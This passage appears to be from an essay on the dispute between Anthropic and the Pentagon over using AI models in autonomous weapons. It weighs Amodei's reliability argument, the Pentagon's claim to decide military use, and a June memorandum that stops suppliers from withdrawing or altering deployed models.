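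Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Anthropic's position is closer to Cummings's than to a call for prohibition, because better evidence could change it.

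Amodei gave no error rate, so outsiders can't check how far the models fell short. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The models tested are now old, and recalling facts is a different task from recognizing a truck. Under Cummings's rule, however, the Pentagon and its suppliers would have to prove that the models were reliable, so Anthropic would not need to prove that they weren't.

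The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate the terms of its military decisions. This argument about who should decide has some force, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, but it does not address whether the models were reliable enough. The assurance about human involvement was also weaker than it sounded, because the contract would have allowed any lawful use. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, so an autonomous weapon that passed its reviews could count as a lawful use.

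The June memorandum favors the Pentagon's position on who decides. Agencies must now ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web notes that a supplier could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns. This makes military sense because soldiers need to know that their equipment will work tomorrow. But a supplier with many customers may be the first to discover a fault, and it could then only warn the Pentagon. During a staged release, only the department that had chosen to field the weapon could decide to stop.
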